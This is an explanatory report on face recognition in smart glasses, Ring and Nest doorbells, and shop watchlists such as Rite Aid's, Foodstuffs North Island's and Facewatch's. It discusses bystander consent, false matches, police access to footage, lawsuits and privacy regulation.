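Glasses that quietly announce "Maria is on your left" would let blind people know who is in a room without having to ask or wait for people to speak. They could also help people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, who see normally but may fail to recognise even close relatives. Ardayfio suggested a version for people with Alzheimer's disease. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard who has to learn the names of 100 students each term, told the Times that he would find such glasses useful, but he also called the technology potentially "incredibly destructive".

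Nearly all of these people need to recognise someone they have already met, and they can do this with a gallery of faces they add themselves. *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* describes glasses by Envision and Solos that help blind users recognise people they have enrolled, and warns that connecting such a feature to a wider social network could create serious security risks.

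Filling a gallery by hand takes time, and a blind user may need help to take clear pictures. Importing contacts from Facebook would be easier, which is a fair argument for Meta's narrower design. Helping blind users is a much weaker justification for identifying strangers from their public accounts, since sighted people can't tell a stranger's name by looking either.

Nguyen's proposal to help emergency crews match unconscious patients with their medical records does require a gallery of strangers' faces. But a hospital could run that search under its own rules, without putting the gallery on consumer glasses.

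Meta's plan to introduce NameTag at a conference for the blind could have been a sensible way to start with the people who would benefit most. But the same document discusses when critics would be distracted, which raises the suspicion that Meta also wanted a sympathetic first audience. Blind people do need help recognizing others, but that need only supports offering the feature to them, and Meta planned to offer it to everyone.

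### The objections of EPIC and EFF

On the day the Times reported the memo, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) announced that it had written to the US Federal Trade Commission and nine states, including California, asking them to investigate and stop the plan. It warned that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics, which would expose those people to stalking and harassment.

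These warnings apply best to a gallery of public accounts. Glasses that named only the wearer's friends would not identify strangers at a protest. At a clinic or support group, though, many people would mind being seen by an acquaintance more than by a stranger. An acquaintance in the room would probably recognise them without glasses, but glasses that recorded everyone in view, as in Meta's patent, could also give the wearer a searchable record of faces he had not noticed at the time.

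EFF argues that bystanders should not have to depend on Meta's goodwill. It points out that Meta would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring NameTag back, or what it had done with any data from internal testing. EFF wants privacy laws with a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue without waiting for a public authority. The June episode supports this argument. Publicity got the code removed in a day, but only because outsiders had looked inside the app, and the removal does not stop Meta from adding it again. If Meta moved the matching to its own servers, outside researchers would find it much harder to see what the feature did.

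### What the recording light tells a bystander

EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025. A bystander's main warning is a small white light on the frame, which comes on when the wearer records or when Meta's AI uses the camera. Meta pointed to this light in its response to I-XRAY, saying that most other recording devices lack one.

Hoda did not notice the recording light, but Ardayfio later wrote on X that the students had covered it. Hoda's experience is therefore a poor test of whether people notice the light, but it does show that the light offers little protection against someone who wants to film in secret. EPIC calls the light small and easy to hide, and Android Authority reports that some people physically disable it.

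Even if a bystander sees the light, she can tell only that the camera is on, not whether the wearer is filming the street, asking the AI to translate a menu or searching for her name. I-XRAY needed only a clear view of a face, so the wearer may already have a usable image by the time she notices the light and turns away. She could ask him to stop recording, but she would not know to ask him to delete a face embedding.

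Meta has done little to change this. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses* notes that the $449 camera model released in September 2026 has the same privacy controls as before. The $349 pair without a camera solves the problem for people near the wearer, and TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* presents it as a way to avoid the privacy backlash. For the always-on glasses, UploadVR reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had questioned how the light should work. People would soon ignore a light that stayed on all day, but they would have no warning if it stayed off.

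## Doorbell cameras that recognise faces: Ring and Google Nest

Amazon and Google sell doorbell cameras that can recognise visitors. The owner names the faces of people who come to the door, and phone alerts then read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". Google has offered this on its Nest cameras for years. Ring, which Amazon owns, released its version, Familiar Faces, in December 2025. The owner chooses whether to use the feature, but it scans everyone who comes close enough to the camera.

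### How Ring puts a name to a visitor

Familiar Faces requires a paid plan and is off until the account owner turns it on, according to Ring's help page, *Familiar Faces*. The software then looks for a face whenever somebody comes within range and compares it with the household's library. Ring (2025) told EFF in written answers that this comparison happens on Amazon's servers, not in the doorbell.

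If the visitor matches someone the owner has named, the name appears in the alert and next to the recording. If not, the software adds the visitor to the library as a "New Face" and sends an alert saying so. The owner can then add a name in the library. Ring tells owners to notify the people they name, but the visitor plays no part in the process. If the software creates two profiles for one person, the owner can merge them by giving both the same name.

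Recognition works only at close range. Ring gives a limit of three to four metres for its sharper cameras and about two metres for 1080p models, and less if the doorbell is high on the wall. Masks, sunglasses, poor light and fast movement also make it less reliable. A doorbell at the end of a long front path would therefore scan visitors but few people on the pavement, while one on a door that opens straight onto the street could scan many passers-by.

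The library holds up to 50 profiles. The owner can filter recordings by person to see all of someone's stored visits. A parent can use this to check when a child came home from school, but a jealous husband can also use it to list every visit by one of his wife's friends. Other people who share the account see the names in alerts but can't manage the feature.

### Thirty days or six months

Before the launch, EFF wrote that Amazon might keep an unnamed person's face data for up to six months, and news reports and a lawsuit have repeated the figure. It came from Ring, which told EFF that it would remove an unnamed profile if the camera did not see that person again within the owner's video storage period. Owners can set that period from 30 to 180 days.

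Later that month, Amazon (2025) told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in a letter that Ring keeps unnamed faces for 30 days, and Ring's help page now gives the same figure. The earlier figure of six months is therefore out of date for unnamed faces. Ring may have changed the rule before launch, or its first answer may have been imprecise.

The 30-day limit on keeping an unnamed profile restarts each time the camera recognises the person, so the profile of someone who delivers to a house every week can last for years.

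Amazon told Markey that Ring keeps named faces until the owner deletes them. Ring also deletes a household's whole library if its cameras recognise nobody for 180 days, but that won't happen while a doorbell recognises the residents every day. A family could therefore unintentionally keep a babysitter's face for years after the babysitter leaves.

### Nest and Apple

Nest works much like Ring. When a camera detects an unfamiliar face, the app asks whether the owner knows the person and offers to save the face. All the cameras in one home share a library of saved faces. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* suggests that the owner can enter a description such as "mail carrier" instead of a name, so Google evidently expects owners to save the faces of workers they don't know.

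| | Ring | Google Nest |
|---|---|---|
| Where the face data is | Amazon's servers | In the camera on newer models, in the cloud on older ones |
| Who can manage the library | The account owner | Everyone in the household's app, with limits for children under 13 |
| Other clues it uses | None listed | Body size and clothing colour, when the face is hidden |

Storing faces in the camera gives the owner some protection. A thief who broke into Google's servers would not find the face libraries of newer cameras there, and Google could not search them all at once. A visitor is less protected, because the camera still scans and may save her face. Google also supports cheaper cameras that Walmart sells under the name onn, and these keep face data in the cloud.

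Apple added face recognition to its Home app in 2020, for cameras made by other companies. A device inside the house, such as an Apple TV, analyses the video, so Apple receives less information than Amazon does from Ring. But the app can also identify people the owner has labelled in his photo library, including a guest who is visiting for the first time.

### A courier with 150 stops a day

If a courier makes 150 deliveries a day and one home in ten uses a familiar-face feature, fifteen cameras would scan his face each day. He could meaningfully consent only if someone asked him before he came within a few metres of each of those doors.

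The householder is often out when a parcel arrives and usually doesn't know who will deliver it. Amazon's servers receive an image of the courier's face but have no way to contact him. A sign on the gate would warn him, but he can't turn back without failing to make the delivery. His employer could ask for his consent in advance, but he might fear losing work if he refused.

Markey asked Amazon in October 2025 how Ring would obtain consent from delivery workers, guests and passers-by. Amazon replied that customers agree to use its products lawfully, and that a message in the app reminds them that the law may require consent. When he asked how it notifies people approaching a house, Amazon referred to the same answer. In practice, Amazon leaves it to the householder to notify people and obtain their consent.

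EFF argues that Amazon may have its own duty to obtain consent, because it collects, processes and stores the data. Whatever the courts decide, Amazon does seem to bear responsibility. The householder turns the feature on, but Amazon designed it to save strangers' faces automatically and could design it differently.

Amazon told Markey that people who want someone else's recording of them deleted should contact the device's owner, because the owner is best placed to find the video. The courier can't tell which 15 of the 150 doors he delivers to have the feature switched on, so he would have to ask at all of them. Even if an owner deleted the courier's profile, his next delivery there would create a new one. Ring could exclude him permanently only by keeping a template of his face to recognise him, and PimEyes's opt-out has the same problem.

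*Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries, Sen. Markey’s Probe Exposes Amazon’s Alarming* (2025), from Senator Markey's office, points out that many of the drivers whom Ring's cameras scan deliver parcels for Amazon. Since Amazon organises their deliveries, it could at least tell them about the scanning, though they would hardly be free to refuse it.

The cameras may also give the courier somebody else's name. If each of the 15 libraries is full, the software compares his face 750 times a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, he would get a wrong name about once in five years of work, and at one in 10,000, once every 13 working days. Ring does not publish its rate. Amazon told Markey that it tests the feature across gender, ethnicity and age but does not release detailed results, so nobody outside the company can tell whether some couriers get wrong names much more often than others.

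Ring could solve much of this by deleting a stranger's embedding as soon as it fails to match anyone in the library. Owners would then have to add people deliberately, perhaps by sending a friend a link to take a selfie, so the friend would know about it. The software would still scan a courier's face briefly, but no household would have a profile of him. Owners could no longer name people from a list of recent visitors.

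### Where the companies switch the feature off

Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) or Quebec, "due to specific legislation". Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) notes that Google's feature is not available in Illinois either. A courier in Chicago should therefore not be in any Ring library, without having to find householders and persuade them to leave him out. His neighbour could still use Frigate to recognise faces at home, because no company controls where people use it.

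The companies had good reason to be careful. Illinois lets people sue over the collection of their face data. EFF reports that Google settled a Texas case for $1.375 billion. One allegation was that Nest cameras captured the face geometry of "any Texan who happens to come into view".

Other places have laws that look strict but have not had this effect. According to EFF, at least 16 US states have recent privacy laws that often require consent before a company collects sensitive data, which usually includes face data. Maryland's law essentially forbids companies to collect such data from bystanders, yet Ring does not list Maryland among the places where the feature is unavailable. Many of these laws leave enforcement to state regulators, who may never act. Washington State has never enforced the biometric privacy law it passed in 2017. Its 2023 law lets individuals sue, but Ring has not excluded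 Washington either.

So the companies seem to respond mainly to the risk of a large payout and less to the wording of a law. EFF also asked Ring to promise to always keep the feature off by default. Ring answered only that customers control whether to turn it on.

Ring lists the feature as available only in the United States and Canada. A news report cited in one of the American lawsuits described a British launch in April 2026, so the list may be incomplete.

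### What bystanders allege in court

Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington State on 1 June 2026. Sigwalt's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ring collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited the homes of friends and relatives, and he believes the company still has his template. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature has collected, with a separate group for Virginians. No court has found these allegations to be true.

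His claims rely mostly on laws written for other purposes. One is Virginia's consumer protection act. Another forbids using a person's picture for trade without written consent, and a third makes it a crime to use a computer to examine someone's identifying information without authority. He also alleges intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law wrong that covers offensive invasions of private life.

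Virginia's newer data protection act requires consent for processing biometric data, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Sigwalt tries to avoid this limit by arguing that a breach of the data act is also an unfair practice under the consumer act.

In September, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). No ruling on the request seems to be public.

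The argument about broader laws looks strong against the part of the case that draws on the data act, because Virginia's legislators chose not to let individuals enforce that act. The argument is weaker against the intrusion claim, which does not depend on any biometric law.

Amazon's other argument points to a real gap in Sigwalt's account of his visits, which gives no address or date. He could probably fill it by asking his relatives to look for his face in their Ring apps, but a courier does not have that option. If courts require bystanders to prove that a camera scanned them before letting them see any company records, the people who know least about the scanning will find it hardest to sue.

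Some of the complaint's other points are less convincing. Ring says it deletes unused libraries after 180 days, with or without a subscription. That is compatible with letting people who cancel their subscription later resume using their saved profiles, which the complaint cites as a reason Ring's deletion periods appear to be untrue. The complaint also values each person's face data at $20 to $134, based on the websites of two identity companies, which are poor evidence of what Sigwalt lost.

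Google faces several similar lawsuits in California. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) describes three (*Fennessy*, *Trevino* and *Miller*), filed between 29 June and 17 July. In *Miller*, a Californian woman alleges that Nest cameras captured her face as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes. She says that the system stores the faces of strangers and children whether or not they match anyone, and that Google does not disclose how long it keeps them. She also argues that Google must know the practice is legally risky, because it disables the feature in Illinois.

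Judge Edward Davila combined the three cases on 4 September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file one amended complaint. Baird Holm reports that another group from Virginia had filed *Morgan v. Google* on 9 July with eight claims, including one under California's right of publicity, which limits commercial use of a person's likeness.

The Nest plaintiffs seek more than $5 million. A class action must exceed that amount to be heard in federal court under the law such cases usually rely on, so the figure is a poor measure of the harm.

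### How police get doorbell footage

Police often don't need a court order for doorbell video, because they can ask the owner, who can ignore the request. Ring runs a service in its Neighbors app through which public safety agencies communicate with residents. Senator Markey objected to an expansion of the service that let police request footage directly from users. Amazon told him that 2,723 police departments and 626 fire departments used the service in November 2025. Senator Markey's office (2022) had reported 2,161 law enforcement agencies three years earlier, more than five times the number in 2019.

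The owner of a doorbell camera can refuse to share a recording, but if the owner agrees, nobody has to ask the people recorded, such as a courier, for permission.

Police can also send Ring a binding legal demand. Amazon says Ring tells the owner before handing anything over, unless it is prohibited from telling them or there is a clear indication that someone used its products illegally. In emergencies, Ring has also provided footage without the owner's consent. By July 2022, it had done so 11 times that year, according to Fox Business' *Amazon’s Ring dinged for handing over footage to law enforcement*.

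Amazon told Markey that police cannot watch live video through Ring, and that Ring does not share biometric data through the Neighbors service. When he asked whether the company gives police the results of face recognition in response to a legal demand, Amazon pointed to its general guidelines for law enforcement. A list of the dates on which face recognition identified "Chris" at a house could be more useful to an investigator than months of unlabelled video.

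Owners can turn on end-to-end encryption, which prevents Ring from viewing their recordings or handing over watchable footage. Familiar Faces, which provides named alerts, does not work with this setting because Amazon's servers need access to unencrypted images to recognise faces.

### Search Party, the Super Bowl and Flock

Ring introduced Search Party in late 2025 to find lost dogs. The dog's owner posts a photo, and software looks for a similar dog in recordings from outdoor Ring cameras nearby. If it finds one, it alerts the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip.

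On 8 February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party that showed cameras across a neighbourhood being used to find a family's dog. Many viewers imagined the same cameras being used to find a person. Three days later, Senator Markey wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, repeating that Ring gave people unknowingly subjected to face recognition no way to consent (Markey, 2026). His office cited people who said they would never buy a Ring doorbell or would take theirs down. These remarks show that people were angry, but not how many gave up their cameras.

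That week, Ring also cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, whose cameras read vehicle number plates for police. The partnership would have let police who use Flock's software request video from Ring owners. Ring said the link would have taken more time and resources than expected and had never gone live. Markey credited the public backlash. Both may be partly right, but the timing suggests that the reaction to the advertisement mattered.

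The cancellation removed one way for police to send requests to owners, but they could still ask by other means. It did not affect Familiar Faces. Senator Markey called the cancellation "a good first step" in a statement from his office and asked Amazon to end face recognition in its doorbells entirely.

### From one household's gallery to a network

The owner of a single doorbell can learn when a courier came to that house, but someone would have to combine the results from many doorbells to follow him across a neighbourhood. In *Ring's Face Scan Plan*, Mario Trujillo of EFF warns that many face recognition cameras in a densely populated city could make it possible to track a person's movements.

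EFF asked Ring whether it could identify every camera that had detected a particular face if law enforcement compelled it to. Ring answered "No". This answer may well be true of its current software, which matches each visitor only against one household's library.

A search across households would not be very hard to build. Ring already holds the face libraries on its own servers, and it presumably uses the same model for every household, which would make embeddings from different homes comparable. Ring would have to write software that compares one face with many libraries and returns the time and address of each match. If even one household had named the person, the search could also return the name. Ring's Search Party already looks for one dog in recordings from many customers' cameras.

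At about 2 KB per embedding, the full libraries of 100,000 households would take about 10 GB, which fits on a phone. False matches would be a bigger problem than storage. Those libraries would contain five million profiles, so at a false match rate of one in a million, each search would return about five wrong people. An investigator could rule out some of them by comparing places and times, but might still send police to the wrong person's door.

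The short range gives pedestrians some protection, though less than it might seem. Suppose one house in 20 has the feature switched on, and its camera gets a usable view of one passer-by in ten. Someone who walks past 200 houses has a chance of

$$1-(1-0.05\times 0.1)^{200}\approx 63\%$$

of at least one camera capturing her face. One sighting does not reveal her route, but the same walk every day would soon produce a pattern. The courier would be much easier to follow, because he walks right up to the doors.

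Google would have more work to do with its newer Nest cameras. It would have to send the wanted face to each camera or make the cameras upload their libraries of faces. A software update could probably do either. Google could still build a network while keeping faces on the cameras, but it would be slower to build and harder to hide from outside researchers.

At present, the companies' own policy and their fear of another reaction like the one to the Super Bowl advertisement are the main barriers to linking separate doorbells into a tracking network. A law against searching across households would be more dependable. Ordinary owners would lose nothing, because a doorbell needs only its owner's library of faces to announce a familiar visitor.

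### Whether doorbell cameras reduce crime

Ring's best-known evidence came from Wilshire Park in Los Angeles, where the company put doorbells on about a tenth of the homes in 2015 and reported that burglaries fell by 55%. A small neighbourhood has few burglaries, so the number can halve by chance, particularly if the trial begins after a bad year. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Wilshire Park had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years.

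Research on security cameras in general is more encouraging. A 2019 review of 40 years of studies, by Eric Piza and colleagues, found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with places without them. But most of those studies looked at public camera systems, often with staff watching the screens. A doorbell camera covers one entrance, and its owner may not look at the alert until hours later.

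Doorbell footage can also help police after a crime, but this seems to happen less often than the number of cameras would suggest. In 2020, NBC News asked 40 police agencies that had worked with Ring about the results, and 13 said the footage had led to no arrests. Others reported arrests, and many did not keep count.

None of this evidence concerns face recognition. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether familiar-face features prevent crime, and there is little reason to expect a large effect, because most burglars are not among the faces a household has saved. Amazon's main argument for Familiar Faces, as it told Markey, is the more modest one that owners can silence alerts about people they know and so notice unusual events. This is convenient for a busy family and might occasionally help someone notice a burglar, but the feature would label both a burglar and a courier on his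 first visit as a "New Face".

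## Shops and venues that scan for listed people

A shop's watchlist contains people the shop wants to keep out, unlike a household's face library, which mostly contains friends and family, so a match can stop someone from buying groceries or collecting medicine. The shop has to decide who belongs on the list, how long they stay on it and what staff should do when one of them walks in.

### How a shop's watchlist works

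Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out unusually detailed rules for listing people at its New Zealand supermarkets. If a man threatens a cashier, staff find him in the store's security footage and choose a clear picture. Two trained employees must agree that he meets the criteria, which include violence, threats, verbal abuse, damage and theft of high-value items. They can also list an accomplice, such as a getaway driver, but they can't list anyone who is under 18 or has a disability.

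The employees need a reasonable belief based on evidence, but not a conviction, a police report or approval from anyone outside the store.

From then on, the software compares everyone who enters that store with its list. If someone doesn't match, it deletes their image and embedding within 60 seconds. If the man comes back and his score reaches the threshold, staff get an alert, and two of them must agree that the faces match before anyone acts. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), reports that staff at Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company with its own trial, may then watch the person, call the police or ask them to leave.

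An offender stays on a Foodstuffs North Island list for up to two years and an accomplice for three months. Either can email the company to ask for removal, stating which store was involved, the date and time of the incident, what happened and why they should be removed. The man who threatened the cashier could easily supply these details, but a woman whom staff had confused with somebody else would not know them, so she would first have to prove her identity and ask what the store held about her.

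Staff may grant removal requests only "in limited circumstances". They must delete an entry at once if they find it inaccurate, and they review the whole list every three months for poor photos and entries that cause too many false alerts.

### Rite Aid's bad photos

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it in December 2023. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement quoted in ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*, the company said it fundamentally disagreed with them. No court tested the evidence, but much of it came from the company's own records.

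In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Staff added tens of thousands of people to the list, and the company generally kept the photos indefinitely. Some photos came from security cameras and employees' phones, and others were pictures of driving licences or video screens. Rite Aid had rules about lighting and angle, but one employee told a vendor that most pictures from its face recognition cameras were not good enough.

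An alert showed an employee both pictures and an instruction, but usually not the similarity score. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Staff often went further than instructed. When the instruction was only to observe someone or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

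Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. One photo from a store in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks. Over 99% of them were in or near Los Angeles, and every outcome employees recorded was "Bad Match". Another person's entry set off over 900 alerts across more than 130 stores in five days. Poor photos can cause many false matches because their embeddings may resemble those of many other people.

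About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the stores with face recognition were in such areas. Black, Asian and Latino customers were therefore more likely to be scanned, even apart from any difference in error rates. Alerts in mainly Black and Asian areas were also more likely to have low scores.

In one incident, staff called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after an alert for someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Comparing the two pictures should have prevented this, so having a person check each alert offers little protection if that person trusts the machine. In another incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme had listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

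The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years and required it to delete the photos and any models made from them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* also set conditions for any later use. The table compares those conditions with Rite Aid's alleged practice and Foodstuffs North Island's current rules.

| | Rite Aid, as alleged | FTC's conditions | Foodstuffs North Island |
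|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for listing | Suspected crime or a police lookout notice | A reasonable basis | Reasonable belief, checked by two employees |
| Longest time on the list | No limit | Five years | Two years |
| How a listed person finds out | Staff told to keep the system secret | Written notice, unless unsafe | General signs, or by asking |
| Review of bad entries | None that worked | Monthly | Every three months |

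The FTC's conditions would have required Rite Aid to hold a monthly review and remove any photo linked to two or more wrong alerts. This rule would have removed the Bronx photo within a few weeks. The company would also have had to acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30. It never had to show that it could meet these conditions, because it closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban ended, as Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025) reported.

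### Madison Square Garden's ban on lawyers

In June 2022 the company that runs Madison Square Garden, a sports and concert arena in New York, banned lawyers whose firms were suing it, whether or not they had done anything wrong at a venue. The ban applied until the cases ended. The company enforced it with software that could identify hundreds of the lawyers from the profile pictures on their firms' websites, according to Malone (2025), in *Exclusionary Tech at Sports and Entertainment Venues*.

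That November, security staff removed a mother from Radio City Music Hall, which the company also runs, when she was taking her daughter's Girl Scout group to a show. Her firm was involved in a case against one of the company's restaurants, but she had no part in it. The company said it had notified the firm of the ban twice in the preceding weeks, according to a working group of the New York State Bar Association.

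The software had identified her correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would only have made the ban more effective. The company could hardly have enforced the ban without face recognition, because no guard can memorise the faces of hundreds of lawyers.

The company told Fortune (2023) that it made sense to keep legal adversaries out, and that it kept images only of people it had banned or considered a security risk. A venue may have some reason to exclude a lawyer working on a case against it, but it has much less reason to exclude that lawyer's colleagues unless it wants to discourage firms from taking such cases. People with claims against the company could then find it harder to get a lawyer.

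Larry Hutcher, who had sued the company on behalf of ticket resellers, challenged the ban with nearly 60 lawyers from his firm. ABA Journal's *Lawyer can see Billy Joel but not Knicks at Madison Square Garden* reports that the first ruling let the company refuse to sell him tickets for basketball and ice hockey games, but the company had to let him in if he had a valid ticket to a concert or show. An appeals court later let the company keep its ban. After that, lawyers could only claim a $500 penalty each time the company turned them away, and possibly file a criminal complaint, according to Fox 5 New York's *Appeals court*.

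Two other visitors sued under a New York City law against profiting from the sale or exchange of biometric data. Federal judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed their case in May 2024. He reasoned that using face recognition to deter lawsuits did not amount to profiting from the data itself, ID Tech reports.

Both cases depended on rules about tickets or trade in data, and neither rule requires a business to have a fair reason for putting someone on a list. A law could require one, for instance by allowing venues to list people only for serious misconduct on their premises. Foodstuffs North Island's criteria already come close to this.

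### The Foodstuffs North Island trial

The best evidence that a watchlist can reduce harm comes from a trial in 25 Foodstuffs North Island supermarkets between 8 February and 7 September 2024. New Zealand's privacy commissioner recommended and monitored the trial. The cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same person, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). They produced 1,742 alerts, about one per store every three days, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches.

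The company raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial and has since raised it to 93%. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner described this number as the likelihood that two images match, but it is a similarity score rather than a probability. Staff confirmed only 69% of the alerts, so an employee who assumed an alert was at least 90% likely to be correct would have overestimated its reliability.

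Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that face recognition reduced serious incidents by 16%. Scarlatti's director told RNZ (2024) that about half of the reduction came from staff approaching people after alerts and half from deterring those people from returning. Foodstuffs first estimated that the trial had prevented 130 incidents. The estimate was about 100 in Scarlatti's report and 115 in Foodstuffs' 2026 assessment. The 2026 figure amounts to fewer than five prevented incidents per store in seven months, or one for every two million scans. Serious incidents range from verbal abuse to assault, so the value of preventing them depends a good deal on how many would have been assaults.

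Scarlatti had meant to compare the 25 stores with others that did not use face recognition, but the comparison stores reported less and less as the trial went on. Citing the commissioner's full report, Sagen explains in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* that the evaluation then had to rely more on changes over time. The stores were also not assigned at random, so if some had joined after an unusually bad few months, their incidents might have fallen even without face recognition.

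Newer figures make pure chance a less likely explanation. Scarlatti estimates that between the start of the trial and early July 2026, the system prevented about 369 serious incidents, a reduction of 13%. It also estimates that shoplifting fell by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%. But the figures from neither period show whether more guards would have worked as well. In a survey by the company, most customers said they would prefer more guards in principle.

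The count of mistakes grew as more people examined the records. Foodstuffs North Island (2024) first reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff worked out who a customer was only after speaking to them. Scarlatti found that staff had approached nine misidentified people and asked two of them to leave. The commissioner found up to 13 failures in checking alerts, plus 104 cases in which the store's notes were unclear. Sagen adds these to get 117 potential failures. This is an upper limit, because many of the unclear cases may have been correct matches, but the true number could be well above 13.

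A Rotorua woman whom staff wrongly accused in front of her son said she had "never in all my life felt so powerless". The NZ Herald reported her saying that nine people compromised for 100 incidents prevented was a high rate of harm. The comparison is fair, but it is hard to settle because the technology makes staff safer while its errors harm a different group, innocent shoppers.

Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* criticised the stores for not recording the ethnicity of the people they misidentified. Without those records, the trial cannot show whether Māori and Pacific shoppers were misidentified more often. In June 2025 the commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high because the cameras scanned everyone, but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. He also warned that the developers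 had not trained the software on New Zealand's population, so staff had to check every alert.

Foodstuffs may already be widening its criteria for listing people. The commissioner said the trial's lists were limited to seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence. The 2026 rules also cover people who damage products or try to steal something expensive.

### Bunnings and the need for consent

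The Australian hardware chain Bunnings scanned customers in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. In November 2024 Australia's privacy commissioner found that the company had broken privacy law. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the main findings. Customers had not consented, and many did not know about the scanning because signs were unclear or missing. Bunnings had not trained staff properly or written clear policies, and it had collected more data than it needed to deal with crime and threats.

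Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the central finding. The law firm Gadens explains that Bunnings did not need customers' permission to scan them because it could document serious theft and repeated threats and violence in its stores. According to the regulator, the OAIC, the tribunal still found that the company had given customers too little notice and should have carried out a formal risk assessment.

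The regulator has rewritten its guidance for retailers to follow the ruling, and says the bar for using face recognition is still high. A small shop with no record of violence would probably not meet it, but a large chain could presumably gather suitable evidence easily. Customers who object to being scanned then have to shop elsewhere, which is hard in a town where every large store scans.

### Facewatch and shared lists

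Facewatch, a British company, supplies face recognition to chains including Sainsbury's, Sports Direct, Home Bargains, Spar and B&M. Carroll's *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that it sent businesses more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026. Sainsbury's had the system in seven London stores in February. By July it was expanding to 150, according to OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post by a face recognition vendor, puts the number at 200 in December, which needs better confirmation.

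A Foodstuffs list applies to a single store, but Facewatch's customers share lists. After one shop reports someone, other shops can receive an alert when that person walks in. Retailers have a reasonable argument for sharing, because a thief banned from one shop can go next door. But if 40 shops share a list, one employee's accusation can exclude a person from all 40, perhaps including every supermarket within reach.

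Sharing lists also makes mistakes harder to catch. Staff in the second shop did not see the alleged theft, so they cannot judge the evidence or recognise the suspect from memory. The pooled list is longer, so every innocent visitor is more likely to be falsely matched.

Byron Long's case shows that face recognition software can identify a shopper correctly and still flag him wrongly, because the accusation against him is false. In April 2025 staff at a B&M in Cardiff told Long, who was 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Security footage showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports that B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused, and that the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the data protection regulator on his behalf.

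Early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London approached Warren Rajah after an alert about somebody else, took his shopping and told him to leave. When he asked why, they pointed to a notice in the window and told him to contact Facewatch, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*. He had to send the company his passport and a photo of his face to find out that he was not on the list.

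Other shoppers reported similar treatment in 2026. A Home Bargains in Chester ejected Ian Clayton, 67, after wrongly connecting him with a theft, and a Budgens told a former police officer, Lavinia McIntyre, to leave. In late November another CaraComp post, *Facial recognition in stores* (2026), described a woman whom Sainsbury's had wrongly banned, though this too is weak evidence. Nobody seems to publish a full count, and any count would miss people who leave quietly.

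Facewatch and Sainsbury's blamed human error for Rajah's ejection, and Facewatch did the same for Long's. This is probably true, but it is a poor defence of the service as a whole, because shops buy alerts so that staff will act on them. Without an alert, staff would probably have had no reason to approach Rajah.

Facewatch claims to be 99.98% accurate, but it is unclear what the figure measures. If it means 99.98% of alerts name the right person, about ten of the 50,000 alerts in April were wrong. If it means the software is right about 99.98% of visitors, a supermarket with 5,000 customers a day would get about one wrong alert a day. Either way, the figure would leave out Long, whose entry was false, and Rajah, whom staff confused with someone else.

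A shared list needs stricter rules than a single shop's. Facewatch could require footage of the alleged offence before it passes an accusation to other shops, and notify the accused person when it has their address. Often it won't, so staff who turn someone away should at least give them a written explanation with the date of the alleged incident and a deadline by which any appeal will be answered. Long could then have produced his receipt, or asked someone to watch the footage, before other shops acted on the entry.

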